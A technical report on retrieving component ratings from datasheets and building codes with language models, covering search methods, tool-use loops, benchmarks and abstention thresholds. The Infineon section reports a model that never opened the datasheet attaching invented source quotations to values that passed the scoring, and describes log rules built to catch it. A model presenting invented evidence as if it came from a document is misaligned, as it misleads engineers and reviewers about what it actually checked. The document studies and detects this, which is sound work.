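- *L* is the length of the passage, and *L*_avg is the average length.
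- *k*₁ and *b* are settings. *k*₁ limits the benefit of repeating a word, and *b* controls the adjustment for length.
- IDF(*t*) is higher for rarer words. A simple version is ln[*N*/(*n* + 1)], where *N* is the number of passages and *n* is the number that contain the word.

Suppose a company's library has 100,000 passages and "NE555" appears in 49 of them. Its IDF is about ln(2,000), or 7.6, so the term helps greatly in finding the right datasheet. But if the system searches only that datasheet, and 49 of its 60 passages contain "NE555", the IDF drops to about 0.2. The part number hardly helps to choose between tables, so the system has to rely on other words.

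To search by meaning, software converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so "highest voltage I can design for" could match "recommended operating conditions" even though they share no words. The drawback for specifications is that passages about the NE555 and the SE555 may also get very similar embeddings.

### Retrieving the right passage

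Two studies of building regulations had conflicting results on which kind of search works better. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering* (Aqib, Hamza and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on 1,436 questions about Canada's national building code. Elasticsearch, a search engine that uses BM25, did best, followed closely by a search based on embeddings of whole sentences. Two other embedding methods did worse.

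The differences were small, with the top result's similarity to the correct passage ranging from 0.81 to 0.845. These scores don't measure how often a method found the correct passage, because a clause about the wrong kind of door could also be similar to the right one. A language model also wrote the questions from pages of the code and was told to avoid tables. The questions therefore probably share more wording with the code than an engineer's would, which favours keyword search.

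Chae and colleagues used 876 questions that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency. They measured the share of relevant provisions that appeared in the search results.

| Search method | In the top 10 | In the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 keywords | 23% | 41% |
| Qwen3 embeddings | 49% | 69% |
| Qwen3 embeddings plus citation links | 53% | 73% |
| BGE-M3 embeddings | 54% | 73% |
| BGE-M3 embeddings plus citation links | 55% | 75% |

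In the Korean study, embeddings found about twice as many relevant provisions in the top ten results as keyword search did. Combining the two rankings worked slightly worse than using embeddings alone. This study is the better guide to ordinary questions because real people wrote the questions it used. But few of those questions would have depended on an exact part number, where keyword search has an obvious advantage.

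#### Following references between clauses

Even the best method in the table left almost half of the relevant provisions out of its top ten results. One reason is that a rule, its definitions and its exceptions are often in different places. One question was whether an open-air corridor counts towards a building's floor area when deciding if a storey is "windowless", which can mean that sprinklers and other equipment are required. The fire-safety decree defines a windowless storey, but a separate building decree sets out how to measure floor area.

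The citation links in the table are an attempt to solve this. Chae and colleagues recorded which provisions cite each other, and gave a bonus to any provision cited by one of the top 15 results. If a provision's original score is *s*, its new score is:

*s* + 0.3 × *B* × (1 − *s*)

A provision's *B* is larger when the provisions that cite it have high scores. It is smaller when those provisions cite many others, or when a large part of the law cites the provision, as with a general opening article.

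Suppose the rule on floor area scores 0.40. One of the top results, which scores 0.80, cites the rule and two other provisions. Two provisions in the whole law cite the rule. *B* is then [0.80/ln 4]/ln 3, or about 0.53, and the rule's score rises to 0.49. If 200 provisions cited the rule, *B* would be 0.11 and the score would rise to 0.42.

The method helped only slightly, improving the top-ten results by 4.6 percentage points with Qwen3 embeddings and by 0.9 with the stronger BGE-M3. It also relies on cross-references, which the government database mostly supplies. A company would have to extract them from its own standards.

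#### Finding a value within a datasheet

Chen and colleagues tested their system on 200 datasheets from six manufacturers, using DeepSeek-V2.5. Besides limiting the search to one datasheet, the system uses each draft answer to refine the next search and looks first in the sections most likely to contain the value, such as "Electrical Characteristics".

| Configuration | Extracted values that were correct |
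|---|---|
| None of the three techniques | 65% |
| All three | 96% |
| All except the limit to one datasheet | 88% |
| All except repeated searching | 80% |
| All except section priorities | 85% |

Repeated searching made the biggest difference. For the P2N2222A transistor, the first search found only that the current gain lies between 40 and 300. The system then asked the user for the operating conditions and searched again for the value under those conditions.

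In a separate comparison, Qwen2.5 without these techniques misread the threshold voltage of another transistor, the 2N7002E, because the minimum and maximum were next to the typical value it needed. A model could make the same kind of mistake by giving the NE555's typical supply current of 10 mA as its maximum, which is 15 mA.

The 96% figure covers only the values that the system extracted, so any it missed would not have lowered the score. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers decided which values were correct. In a second test, on 60 datasheets, four models' scores rose from 60–65% to 94–97%. However, DeepSeek's starting figures are identical in both tests, including an average response time of 498.5 milliseconds, so the researchers may have reused them.

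#### Matching clauses with fixed rules

Another option is to keep the language model out of the search. Sun, Chen and Bai (2026), in *Triple-Phase Precision Control for Fire Safety Regulations Retrieval Combating LLM Hallucination Risks*, converted fire regulations into a standard data format and used a fixed algorithm to match questions to clauses. The language model only summarises the clauses that the algorithm finds. Sun and colleagues report fewer errors than with commercial chatbots that searched either the web or uploaded files.

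Fixed retrieval rules suit precise requests, such as a clause number or a part number and a parameter. They also make mistakes easier to trace, because the same question always leads to the same clause. But the rules can still match the wrong clause, and the model can leave a condition out of its summary.

### A correct and a failed retrieval for the NE555

The question about the NE555's supply voltage could go right or wrong like this, even if both systems start with revision K:

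| Step | Correct retrieval | Failed retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | Each voltage stays with its chip and the table's title | The voltages survive, but the titles of the tables are lost |
| Divide and index | Each table is one passage, labelled with its title | Two unlabelled passages both give supply voltages |
| Retrieve | Recommended operating conditions | Absolute maximum ratings |
| Answer | 16 V, citing the recommended operating conditions for the NE555 | 18 V, citing the datasheet |

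The failed answer cites a real datasheet for the right chip, and anyone who searches that datasheet for "18 V" will find that figure. The answer would also have to name the table the figure came from for a reader to see the mistake.

### When the system retrieves only part of the rules

SearchFireSafety also tests what models do when retrieval finds a rule but misses a provision the rule depends on. Chae and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 3,395 multiple-choice questions that each need two linked provisions. One asks which definition of floor area applies to windowless storeys.

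Five models received both provisions, then only the first. One answer option was that the question can't be answered from the information given, which is correct when the second provision is missing. The prompt included instructions to use only the supplied text and to pick this option if the answer wasn't there.

| Model | Correct with no documents | Correct with both provisions | Correctly declined with one provision |
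|---|---|---|---|
| Exaone 3.5, 7.8B | 58% | 82% | 52% |
| HyperClovaX, 14B | 65% | 84% | 43% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 56% | 79% | 51% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 61% | 86% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 85% | 72% |

When given only one of the two provisions, the four smaller models gave an unsupported answer about half the time, while GPT-4o did so 28% of the time. GPT-4o was also more cautious when given both provisions, declining 13% of the questions and getting only 1.3% wrong.

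Some of these unsupported answers were probably correct, because the models could answer more than half of the questions from memory, without any documents. They are still a problem for an engineer, because they seem to come from the supplied text when they don't.

Further training on legal texts made the two Qwen3 models more accurate when given both provisions or neither, but worse at detecting that one was missing. A company that trains a model on its own standards might see the same effect.

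The real questions required full written answers. GPT-4o answered correctly 25% of the time without documents, 44% with five passages found by a search, and 59% with the right provisions. The search gave a little over half the improvement that the right provisions did. Another copy of GPT-4o graded the answers. It was stricter than human raters, accepting 62% of the answers in a check where they accepted 72%.

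### Answering with a citation

In the last step, the model writes the answer and cites its source. A chatbot's web search feature also performs the earlier steps, drawing its documents from the internet. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the resulting citations support the answers.

HalluHard consists of 950 opening questions about law, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions after each one. The models being tested have to cite sources for their factual claims, and an automatic judge finds and reads those sources, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In programming, the whole response counts as a hallucination if it includes, for example, an invented package or function.

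| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Web search halved Claude's average rate, but with search Claude did slightly worse in programming and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in law.

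A true claim counted as a hallucination if the model cited the wrong paper for it, which is easy to do from memory. The share of Claude's claims that were false may therefore be lower than its 60% hallucination rate without search.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues measured the two kinds of failure separately:

| Share of claims | Claude Opus 4.5 | With web search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With web search |
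|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source missing or wrong | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Source doesn't support the claim | 83.9% | 29.5% | 73.8% | 51.6% |

When the models could search, most cited sources were real, and nearly all the remaining hallucinations were claims that the cited source didn't support. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Claude may have done better because it cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers.

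Datasheets and standards are usually PDFs, so a model could easily cite the right datasheet without having read the table. Attaching the file avoids that problem, and tools that let the model open and search the PDF can too.

The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with two human raters 88% of the time on whether a source supports a claim, while the raters agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Differences of a few points, such as Claude's in programming, may therefore mean little.

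Wrong citations can also persist in a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply came up again later. An engineer who notices that a chatbot has used the wrong datasheet may do better to start a new conversation than to correct the chatbot and continue.

HalluHard doesn't include engineering questions, and the newest Claude and GPT models in the study are Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Results on this test for their successors are hard to find. On a separate Google benchmark, described in Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 31% on questions without search, 73% on questions with search and 62% on grounding. The three parts use different tasks, so the gaps between them don't measure the effect of search. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored only about 70% on grounding, so errors in using a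 source aren't limited to one company's models.

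## Having the model look up values with tools

A model with tools can look for the right table itself instead of relying on passages picked by a search system. But it usually also chooses when to use a tool, so it can answer without looking anything up.

### The tool-use loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for software developers, describes tool use as a contract between an application and the model. The model never runs anything itself. It writes a structured request, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes much the same loop:

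1. The application sends the model the user's question and a list of tools, with the inputs that each tool accepts.
2. The model replies with an answer or a tool call, such as a request to look up "NE555".
3. If the reply is a tool call, the application runs the tool.
4. The application sends the whole conversation back to the model with the result added.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model answers or reaches a limit.

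Suppose an engineer asks whether an NE555 can run from a 15 V supply that may be 10% too high. The calls could go like this:

| Tool call | Result |
|---|---|
| Find the datasheet for "NE555" | SLFS022, revision K |
| Open the recommended operating conditions | NE555 supply voltage: 4.5 to 16 V |
| Calculate 15 × 1.10 | 16.5 |

The answer is no, because 16.5 V is above the operating limit of 16 V, although it is below the absolute maximum of 18 V. An engineer who doubts the answer can check the log of tool calls to see which table the 16 V limit came from.

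Anthropic advises against tools when the model can answer from training alone, as with translation or general knowledge. That is sensible for translation, but a model may also treat a rating it has only partly learned as general knowledge. Developers can require a tool call, though this can cause other problems.

### Exact lookups and calculations

Tools can let a model search for an exact part number, but exact search isn't always better than search by meaning. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) compared the two in several programs that let a model search, including Claude Code and Codex. Each kind of search worked better in some programs than in others, even when the text stayed the same.

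A model that finds the right value can still copy it incorrectly or make an arithmetic mistake. *LLM-Driven, Datasheet-Aware Automated Hardware Compatibility Verification...* (Qiao and Dick, 2026) describes DEVICES, a system that checks whether the parts planned for a circuit board will work together and guards against both kinds of error.

DEVICES first stores each datasheet property under an ID, along with its conditions and the product variants it applies to. The model selects properties by ID and a script fetches the stored originals, so the model can't alter a value at this stage. The model then writes a short Python program to compare the values. The model could still mistype a number there, but the program is easy to inspect.

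Fixed rules determine what the program has to compare. For two chips that exchange data, one rule covers the voltage that represents a 1:

- The lowest voltage the sender guarantees must be at least the lowest that the receiver recognises.
- The highest voltage the sender produces must not exceed the highest that the receiver accepts.

If a datasheet doesn't state the receiver's upper limit, DEVICES uses the pin's operating range, or the absolute maximum if that range is missing too. Using the absolute maximum is risky because it could lead DEVICES to approve a design that runs a part above its recommended voltage. The same substitution turns the NE555's 16 V into 18 V.

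Another rule adds up the power that a component has to receive:

*P* = *P*_self + Σ *P_S*/*η_S*

*P*_self is the component's own consumption, *P_S* is the power needed by each part it supplies, and *η_S* is the efficiency of that supply path. A simple regulator that turns 5 V into 3.3 V has an efficiency of roughly 3.3/5, or 66%. If the parts it supplies need 330 mW, it has to receive about 500 mW, plus its own consumption.

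Qiao and Dick tested DEVICES on seven designs, with 34 datasheets totalling 1,210 pages.

| Method | Checks done correctly |
|---|---|
| Whole datasheets and a plain request | 14.9% |
| Whole datasheets and the written rules | 62.7% |
| DEVICES | 97.5% |

A check counted as correct only if it used the right properties, followed the right procedure and reached the right conclusion. With the plain request, the model therefore lost marks for leaving out checks it had not been asked to make, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. The researchers wrote both the rules and the reference answers, which may also favour their system, although they report an independent check of the answers.

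They report that none of the three methods used values from outside the documents. The mistakes came from choosing and combining real values incorrectly. In one case, the model paired the current limit of a 5 V-tolerant pin with the voltage levels of a 3.3 V pin, as if they belonged together.

*DS2Agent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also prepares the datasheet in advance, turning it into linked records that a model can query for facts, device behaviour and operating steps. In a test of 100 questions about ten devices, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 97 with these records and 87 with the same datasheets as plain text. It also used 44.8% fewer tokens to answer when it had the records.

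The biggest gain was on timing, where the score rose from 16 to 20 out of 20. On electrical characteristics and interference, it rose only from 7 to 8 out of 10, so the evidence that prepared records help with ratings in particular is weak.

### The Infineon datasheet study

Ye and Lin, of the German chipmaker Infineon, studied the whole process in August 2026 while choosing models for an internal service that extracts values from datasheets. Their test had 25 claims about three components: 11 about a barometer (the DPS310), 9 about a light sensor (the Si115x) and 5 about a current sensor (the ACS70331). They chose the ACS70331 because it is discontinued and probably rare in training data.

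The models had tools to load a datasheet, read a section, extract a table, search the text and inspect a page. An answer passed if its value, unit and conditions matched the datasheet. Each model attempted every claim three times.

| Model | Claims passed out of 25, by repeat | Average time per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25, 25, 25 | 76 s |
| GPT-5.1 | 25, 25, 25 | 236 s |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23, 19, 15 | 130 s |
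| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning switched off | 25, 24, 24 | 64 s |

Qwen's average of 19 is a poor measure of how well it reads datasheets, because in most of its failures it ended its turn without submitting an answer. This was caused by a known fault in how its serving software handles reasoning. Claude and GPT-5.1 also passed all 12 claims about a fourth component, the A4988 motor driver.

The scoring matched pieces of text, so it could wrongly accept "1.7" when the required value was "1". Ye and Lin compared the numerical values in the 73 passing runs whose full answers they had kept, and all 73 still passed.

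Three of the five human-written reference answers for the ACS70331 were wrong, and Ye and Lin noticed only because the models gave different answers. One reference answer gave the maximum supply current as 7.5 mA, which is the start-up current in another row, instead of 6 mA. Ye and Lin would not have noticed mistakes that the models also made.

A late code review also found that the prompts had been revealing the answers. Ye and Lin fixed this and reran all the tests, so the error doesn't affect the results above, but they had chosen the claims and most of the scoring rules before the fix.

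#### When tools were worth the cost

Ye and Lin also sent each model the whole datasheet in a single call, without tools. The outcome was the same as with tools in 68 of 75 cases. Using tools cost about $0.38 per claim for Claude and $0.16 for GPT-5.1, which was 1.2 and 1.8 times as much as the single call. They recommend the single call for documents that fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

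Tools helped models find values in a 397-page datasheet for a power-management chip. Without tools, Infineon's connection to Claude rejected the datasheet because it was over 100 pages, and the document exceeded GPT-5.1's context window. Qwen could take in all the pages as images, but this used 208,000 tokens. With tools, each model found all five requested values in 83 to 139 seconds. Ye and Lin ran this test only once and didn't compare tools with retrieval-augmented generation.

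Whole datasheets worked much worse in Qiao and Dick's tests, but the tasks were different. Each Infineon question asked for one named value from one document of at most 65 pages. To check a board, a model had to find many values in several datasheets and track the conditions that applied to each. Five of those datasheets totaled about 223,000 tokens.

#### Correct values from an unopened datasheet

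The study's most important finding came from a failure during development. The service needed answers in a fixed format, with separate fields such as the value and the supporting text. Developers can enforce a format by blocking every token that would break it. An introduction by vLLM, whose software served Qwen, compares this to giving the model a template.

The restriction applied only to Claude's final answer, but it applied to Qwen's output from the first token and blocked the token that begins a tool call. Qwen could not open the datasheet, so it filled in the template with invented source text.

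The model's values were correct for every claim, so a comparison with the datasheet gave it full marks. A person discovered the problem by reading the log and seeing no tool calls. Ye and Lin solved this by having the model submit its answer through a tool, which enforces the format without blocking other calls.

The correct values probably didn't come from Qwen's weights. Qwen gave them before the researchers fixed the leak, so the prompts probably contained the answers. When a slightly newer Qwen model later had neither documents nor leaked answers, it answered five questions, all incorrectly. The failure shows that a model can attach an invented source to a correct value, but it is weak evidence that the model had learned the values.

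#### Two rules for spotting unread documents

Ye and Lin then wrote two rules to apply to the log of any run whose answer matches the datasheet:

- **Tool bypass:** flag the run if the model never navigated the datasheet.
- **Skipped verification:** flag it if the model navigated the datasheet but never searched its text or extracted a table.

The rules were tested on 50 deliberately faulty runs with Claude. Of these, 25 lacked the navigation tools and 25 lacked the search and table tools, but a correct value was supplied each time. The rules caught all 50 faults, while comparing values with the datasheet caught none.

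That perfect score was guaranteed because the rules flag missing tool calls, and a model can't call a tool it doesn't have. The test shows that the rules work as written, but not what share of real failures they would catch.

The rules also raised no flags on 207 normal runs with correct answers. But those runs repeat the same 25 claims, so Ye and Lin calculate that the rules could still wrongly flag up to about 11% of claims. The models searched the text or extracted a table about five times per run on average, so only a badly broken run would trigger the second rule.

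Infineon's live service uses somewhat different rules, which by July 2026 had covered only 14 relevant jobs and flagged none. An audit of three runs showed that the software couldn't find 17 of 84 extracted values in their source documents. It flagged none of them, because it raised an alarm only if the search crashed.

#### Empty and wrong documents

A model can also call the right tools and read the wrong thing. Ye and Lin tested this by making the tools either return nothing or open the motor driver's datasheet whatever the question. In a third test, they removed the document tools. Each figure is out of 25 questions.

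| | Claude answered | Claude right | GPT-5.1 answered | GPT-5.1 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document tools | 17 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Tools that returned nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tools that opened the wrong datasheet | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

When the documents were empty or wrong, the two models answered in only 8 of 100 runs, all incorrectly. Six of those answers came from the wrong datasheet and two came from memory. Claude, for example, copied a row from the motor driver's table when asked for the light sensor's operating temperature.

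Neither rule can catch such answers, since the model did open and search a document. Checking whether the quoted text appears in the intended datasheet would work better, and this check flagged all six misreadings. Comparing the part number on the opened document with the one in the question should also help. The study leaves out Qwen here because the software forced the model to keep calling tools, and it usually ran out of tokens.

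Claude had no datasheet in either test, but it answered 17 questions when it had no tools and only 1 when it had tools that returned nothing. An empty search result may signal to the model that the information is missing. Without that signal, the model is more likely to guess.

All seven of Claude's correct answers without tools came with an invented quotation. Six were about the DPS310, the most widely documented of the three components, and none were about the discontinued ACS70331. This fits the theory that models recall common facts better than rare ones.

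### Matching the datasheet and being physically true

A value can match the datasheet and still be false, because datasheets contain mistakes. Ye and Lin also tried to check their claims against physical measurements from a causal chamber, a test apparatus with built-in sensors, including the barometer and the light sensor. They could settle only 2 of the 37 claims this way.

| Why the chamber couldn't settle a claim | Claims | Example |
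|---|---|---|
| It had no way to test the component | 17 | All claims about the current sensor and the motor driver |
| It couldn't create or observe the necessary conditions | 12 | The light sensor's standby current at 1.8 V |
| It had no trusted reference to compare with | 5 | The barometer's absolute accuracy |
| Its measurements weren't precise enough | 1 | The barometer's relative accuracy |

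The barometer shows the difference between the last two reasons. The chamber has four DPS310 sensors, but even if they agree, they could all be wrong by the same amount. Confirming their absolute accuracy would require a more accurate instrument. For relative accuracy, the datasheet allows an error of ±0.06 hPa, which is smaller than the chamber's measurement uncertainty of about 0.08 hPa.

Even the two confirmations are weak evidence. The measured air pressure was within the barometer's stated operating range, and the light sensor's output fit within its stated number of bits. A test laboratory could check many more of the claims, so the low total mostly reflects the limits of this apparatus.

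Ye and Lin also altered the barometer's stated range in steps until the real pressure fell outside it. Claude extracted the altered limits correctly every time, so its answers kept passing the comparison with the datasheet. The physical check went from pass to inconclusive to fail, exposing an error in the datasheet that even careful reading could not have revealed.

Measuring one chip can't confirm a limit that the datasheet guarantees for every chip. An NE555 that draws 9 mA is consistent with the typical value of 10 mA and the maximum of 15 mA, but another NE555 could still draw 16 mA. Yang and colleagues therefore store measurements separately, under the individual device they came from, so that a measurement can never overwrite a datasheet value.

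### Checking a circuit design against datasheets

DRCY, a product of the American company AllSpice, checks an engineer's circuit diagram against component datasheets before a factory makes the board. Dumont, Herbert and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *DRCY*. One model groups related components and extracts their part numbers. The software looks these up in the distributor DigiKey's database or the customer's own library, and downloads the datasheets. Other models extract pin functions, absolute maximum ratings and recommended operating conditions, and compare them with the diagram.

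Another model scores each extraction out of 10. Pin functions count for 40%, completeness for 25%, advice on using the part for 20% and typical circuits for 15%. If the score is too low, DRCY tries another source, up to five attempts in all, and keeps the best result. The criteria don't include whether the datasheet is for the right part, so a thorough extraction from the wrong variant could score well.

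DRCY also reviews each group of components several times, and another model reconciles the findings. This should reduce random mistakes in the reviews. It is less likely to catch a wrong rating, because every reviewer receives the same extracted values.

Dumont and colleagues report no accuracy figures, and the available evidence comes from AllSpice's marketing. The company's *How hardware engineering teams evaluate DRCY* describes a two-week trial at an unnamed American defence manufacturer. DRCY flagged 26 issues, including 4 real ones that human reviewers had missed. AllSpice doesn't break down the other 22, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. It also reports that DRCY found every error the engineers had planted, but doesn't say how many there were.

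In a few cases during the trial, DRCY retrieved the datasheet for the wrong variant or misread the right one, and the engineers considered this one of the biggest influences on its accuracy. AllSpice responded by building its own datasheet service. When DRCY can't find a datasheet, it reports it missing so the engineer can upload it, according to AllSpice's *drcy ai design review*.

Dumont's *Under the hood* gives the best published example of a rating check. DRCY found capacitors totalling 310 nF where page 3 of the datasheet required 10 µF, about 32 times as much. DRCY cites a page for every finding, so an engineer can check one like this quickly. Dumont acknowledges some findings will be wrong, especially on unfinished designs.

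DRCY starts from parts that an engineer has already chosen. Its results therefore don't show whether a model could choose suitable ones itself.

### Designing a board from datasheets

*HWE-Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and Pan, 2026) tests models on that harder job. It has a library of 2,914 datasheets and 300 circuit boards based on real projects. For each board, the model divides the circuit into modules, chooses components for them from the library, connects the pins within each module and then joins the modules together. Software checks the connections and simulates the circuit.

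| | Average of six models | Best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Connection checks | 71.8% | 77.7% |
| Simulation checks | 58.7% | 67.9% |
| Whole design correct | 5.7% | 8.2% |

The last row is much lower because one mistake is enough to fail a design. If a board had ten independent checks and a model passed each one 78% of the time, it would pass all ten only about 8% of the time. This is only an illustration, since the benchmark's boards have different numbers of checks and errors tend to cluster.

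The models very accurately connected pins with familiar names, such as RST for reset. They had more trouble with pins that have several functions and with parts that need several ground connections. In a soldering-station design, one model confused the roles of two transistors and then tried to connect one of them to a conflicting pin on the microcontroller. It no longer confused them when the prompt made it work out the signal path first.

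These errors concern wiring. The benchmark shows much less about component choice and ratings because it doesn't score either one separately. A simulation could fail because of a badly chosen part or because the right part had one wire on the wrong pin. The researchers had also reduced the datasheets to component descriptions and pin definitions, so the models may never have seen many of the voltage and current limits.

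## Deciding when the model should decline to answer

Documents and tools reduce how often a model has to guess, but a search can return nothing, and many people ask without attaching anything. Ye and Lin's tests showed that a model without documents may answer anyway, and often wrongly. An engineer therefore needs a rule for when a model should give a value. The minimum chance of being right that the rule should require can be calculated with one line of algebra, but estimating how likely a particular answer is to be right is much harder.

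### How sure the model needs to be

Suppose a right value is worth 1 point to the engineer, a wrong one costs *L* points and "I don't know" scores 0. If the value has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is *p* − *L*(1 − *p*). This is above zero only when *p* is greater than:

*t* = *L*/(1 + *L*)

Kalai and colleagues call *t* the correctness threshold. They trace the idea of penalising errors to control abstention back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow.

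The stakes are low when an engineer asks which company makes a part in order to find its datasheet. A right answer saves a minute and a wrong one wastes a minute, so *L* is 1 and the threshold is 50%. A wrong safety rating, such as the maximum supply voltage of a chip in a medical device, might do 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, so *L* is 99 and the threshold is 99%.

| Chance that the value is right | Expected score, harmless lookup (*L* = 1) | Expected score, safety rating (*L* = 99) |
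|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.2 | −59 |
| 60% | +0.2 | −39 |
| 90% | +0.8 | −9 |
| 99% | +0.98 | 0 |
| 99.5% | +0.99 | +0.5 |

A single *L* is a simplification, because overestimates and underestimates can do different amounts of harm. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a sign showing an elevator's capacity, where an overestimate is especially dangerous. For the NE555, designing for 18 V instead of 16 V could shorten the chip's life, while designing for 15 V would only rule out a few usable power supplies. An engineer who doesn't know which way the model is likely to err should use the higher value of *L*.

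The formula also assumes that an unanswered question is worth nothing, which undervalues declining when the engineer can easily check the datasheet. If declining leads the engineer to look up the right value, and that is worth *v* points after subtracting the effort, the threshold rises to (*L* + *v*)/(1 + *L*). With *L* at 1 and *v* at 0.9, it is 95% instead of 50%. Even if a wrong answer carries no penalty (*L* = 0), the threshold is still 90%.

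#### Inflated confidence

The threshold works only if *p* is the real chance of being right, and models usually overestimate it. Suppose a model gives 100 safety ratings and assigns each a 99.5% chance of being right, so all of them pass the threshold. If that estimate is accurate, the expected total is +50 points. If only 98 are right, the total is 98 − 2 × 99 = −100, and if 90 are right, it is −900.

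For harmless lookups, the same 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones would still score +80. Inflated confidence therefore does the most damage when the threshold is high, because overstating confidence by one or two percentage points is then enough to do harm.

One remedy is to ignore the model's stated confidence and measure accuracy. The engineer tests the model on questions with known answers and counts how many of the answers that the rule would release are right. The engineer also counts the right answers that the rule withholds, because a rule can avoid releasing wrong values by withholding everything.

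A higher threshold takes more answers to test. A model that is right 99% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering 299 questions without a mistake, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. An engineer would therefore want about 300 released answers, all correct, before trusting a rule with safety ratings. If one answer is wrong, the number needed rises to about 470. For a 50% threshold, five correct answers in a row give similar assurance.

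### Telling the model what a mistake costs

Most tests don't give a model the scoring rules for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues tried open rubrics, their term for stating the scoring in the prompt. They tested four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer.

The prompts expressed each penalty as partial credit for declining, worth 0, 50%, 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer. This creates the same incentive as the penalty. If a right answer earns 1, declining earns *t* and a wrong answer earns 0, subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −*L* for a wrong answer.

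The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. The system gives the first answer if they are and declines to answer otherwise.

They first ran this without mentioning any scoring. The published scores imply roughly these results per 100 questions:

| | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, after the consistency check | Wrong, after the consistency check |
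|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed between 10 and 32 wrong answers per 100 questions, but it also withheld between 3 and 13 right ones. Every model would have scored lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. If wrong answers are penalized, the check raises the scores of all four models once the penalty is a little more than half the credit for a right answer.

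Answers that pass the check are still far too inaccurate to use for a safety rating, where the threshold is 99%. About 87% of them were right for Gemini 3 Pro and 63% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Stating the penalty also helped, even without the check. These are the average scores per question with a penalty of 1:

| | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
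| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

At penalties of 3 and 9, the models declined more often, but not often enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by replying "I don't know" to every question. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right, although the prompt made answering worthwhile only when an answer was more than 90% likely to be right. Adding the check improved the scores at both penalties.

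When the prompt stated that there was no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining, and accuracy rose by one or two points. Open rubrics therefore remove the conflict between reducing hallucination and doing well on a leaderboard, which is the main reason Kalai and colleagues propose them.

GPT-5-mini declined most SimpleQA questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring. When told to make its best guess, it declined only 1.5% of them. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of all questions, and its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so GPT-5-mini had mostly been declining questions it would have answered wrongly.

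An engineer can copy the technique by adding a sentence to the prompt such as "A wrong value loses nine points and a right one gains one, so answer only if you are more than 90% sure." Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely write prompts like this. The results at higher penalties also suggest that, even with a 90% threshold in the prompt, the model's answers may be right less than 90% of the time.

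### When both answers contain the same mistake

A consistency check assumes that wrong answers differ from each other, which is a poor assumption for a chip with two plausible voltages.

Suppose a model gives the right value 40% of the time and its other answers are spread evenly over 100 wrong values. Two answers will then both be right 16% of the time and share a wrong value 0.36% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 98% of the time.

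Now suppose the model answers either 16 V, which is correct, or 18 V, the NE555's absolute maximum. Two answers will both be 16 V in 16% of cases and both be 18 V in 36%. When they agree, they are right only 31% of the time, compared with 40% for a single answer.

Asking a third or fourth time makes this worse, because the more likely value becomes the majority answer more often. Asking a different model may not help either, since models can invent the same details, as they did with package names in Churilov's tests, and two models that read the same wrong table will also agree. So while disagreement is good evidence that at least one answer is wrong, a match is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

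### Asking the model to abstain and checking its evidence

Where a model has documents, a rule can also take into account whether they support the answer. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared two ways of doing this. One is an instruction to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. The other is a gate, a piece of software that blocks an answer if its support score is too low:

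*S* = 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3

- *A* is the share of three answers that agree with the majority.
- *P* measures how similar the answer stays when someone rephrases the question.
- *C* is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text.

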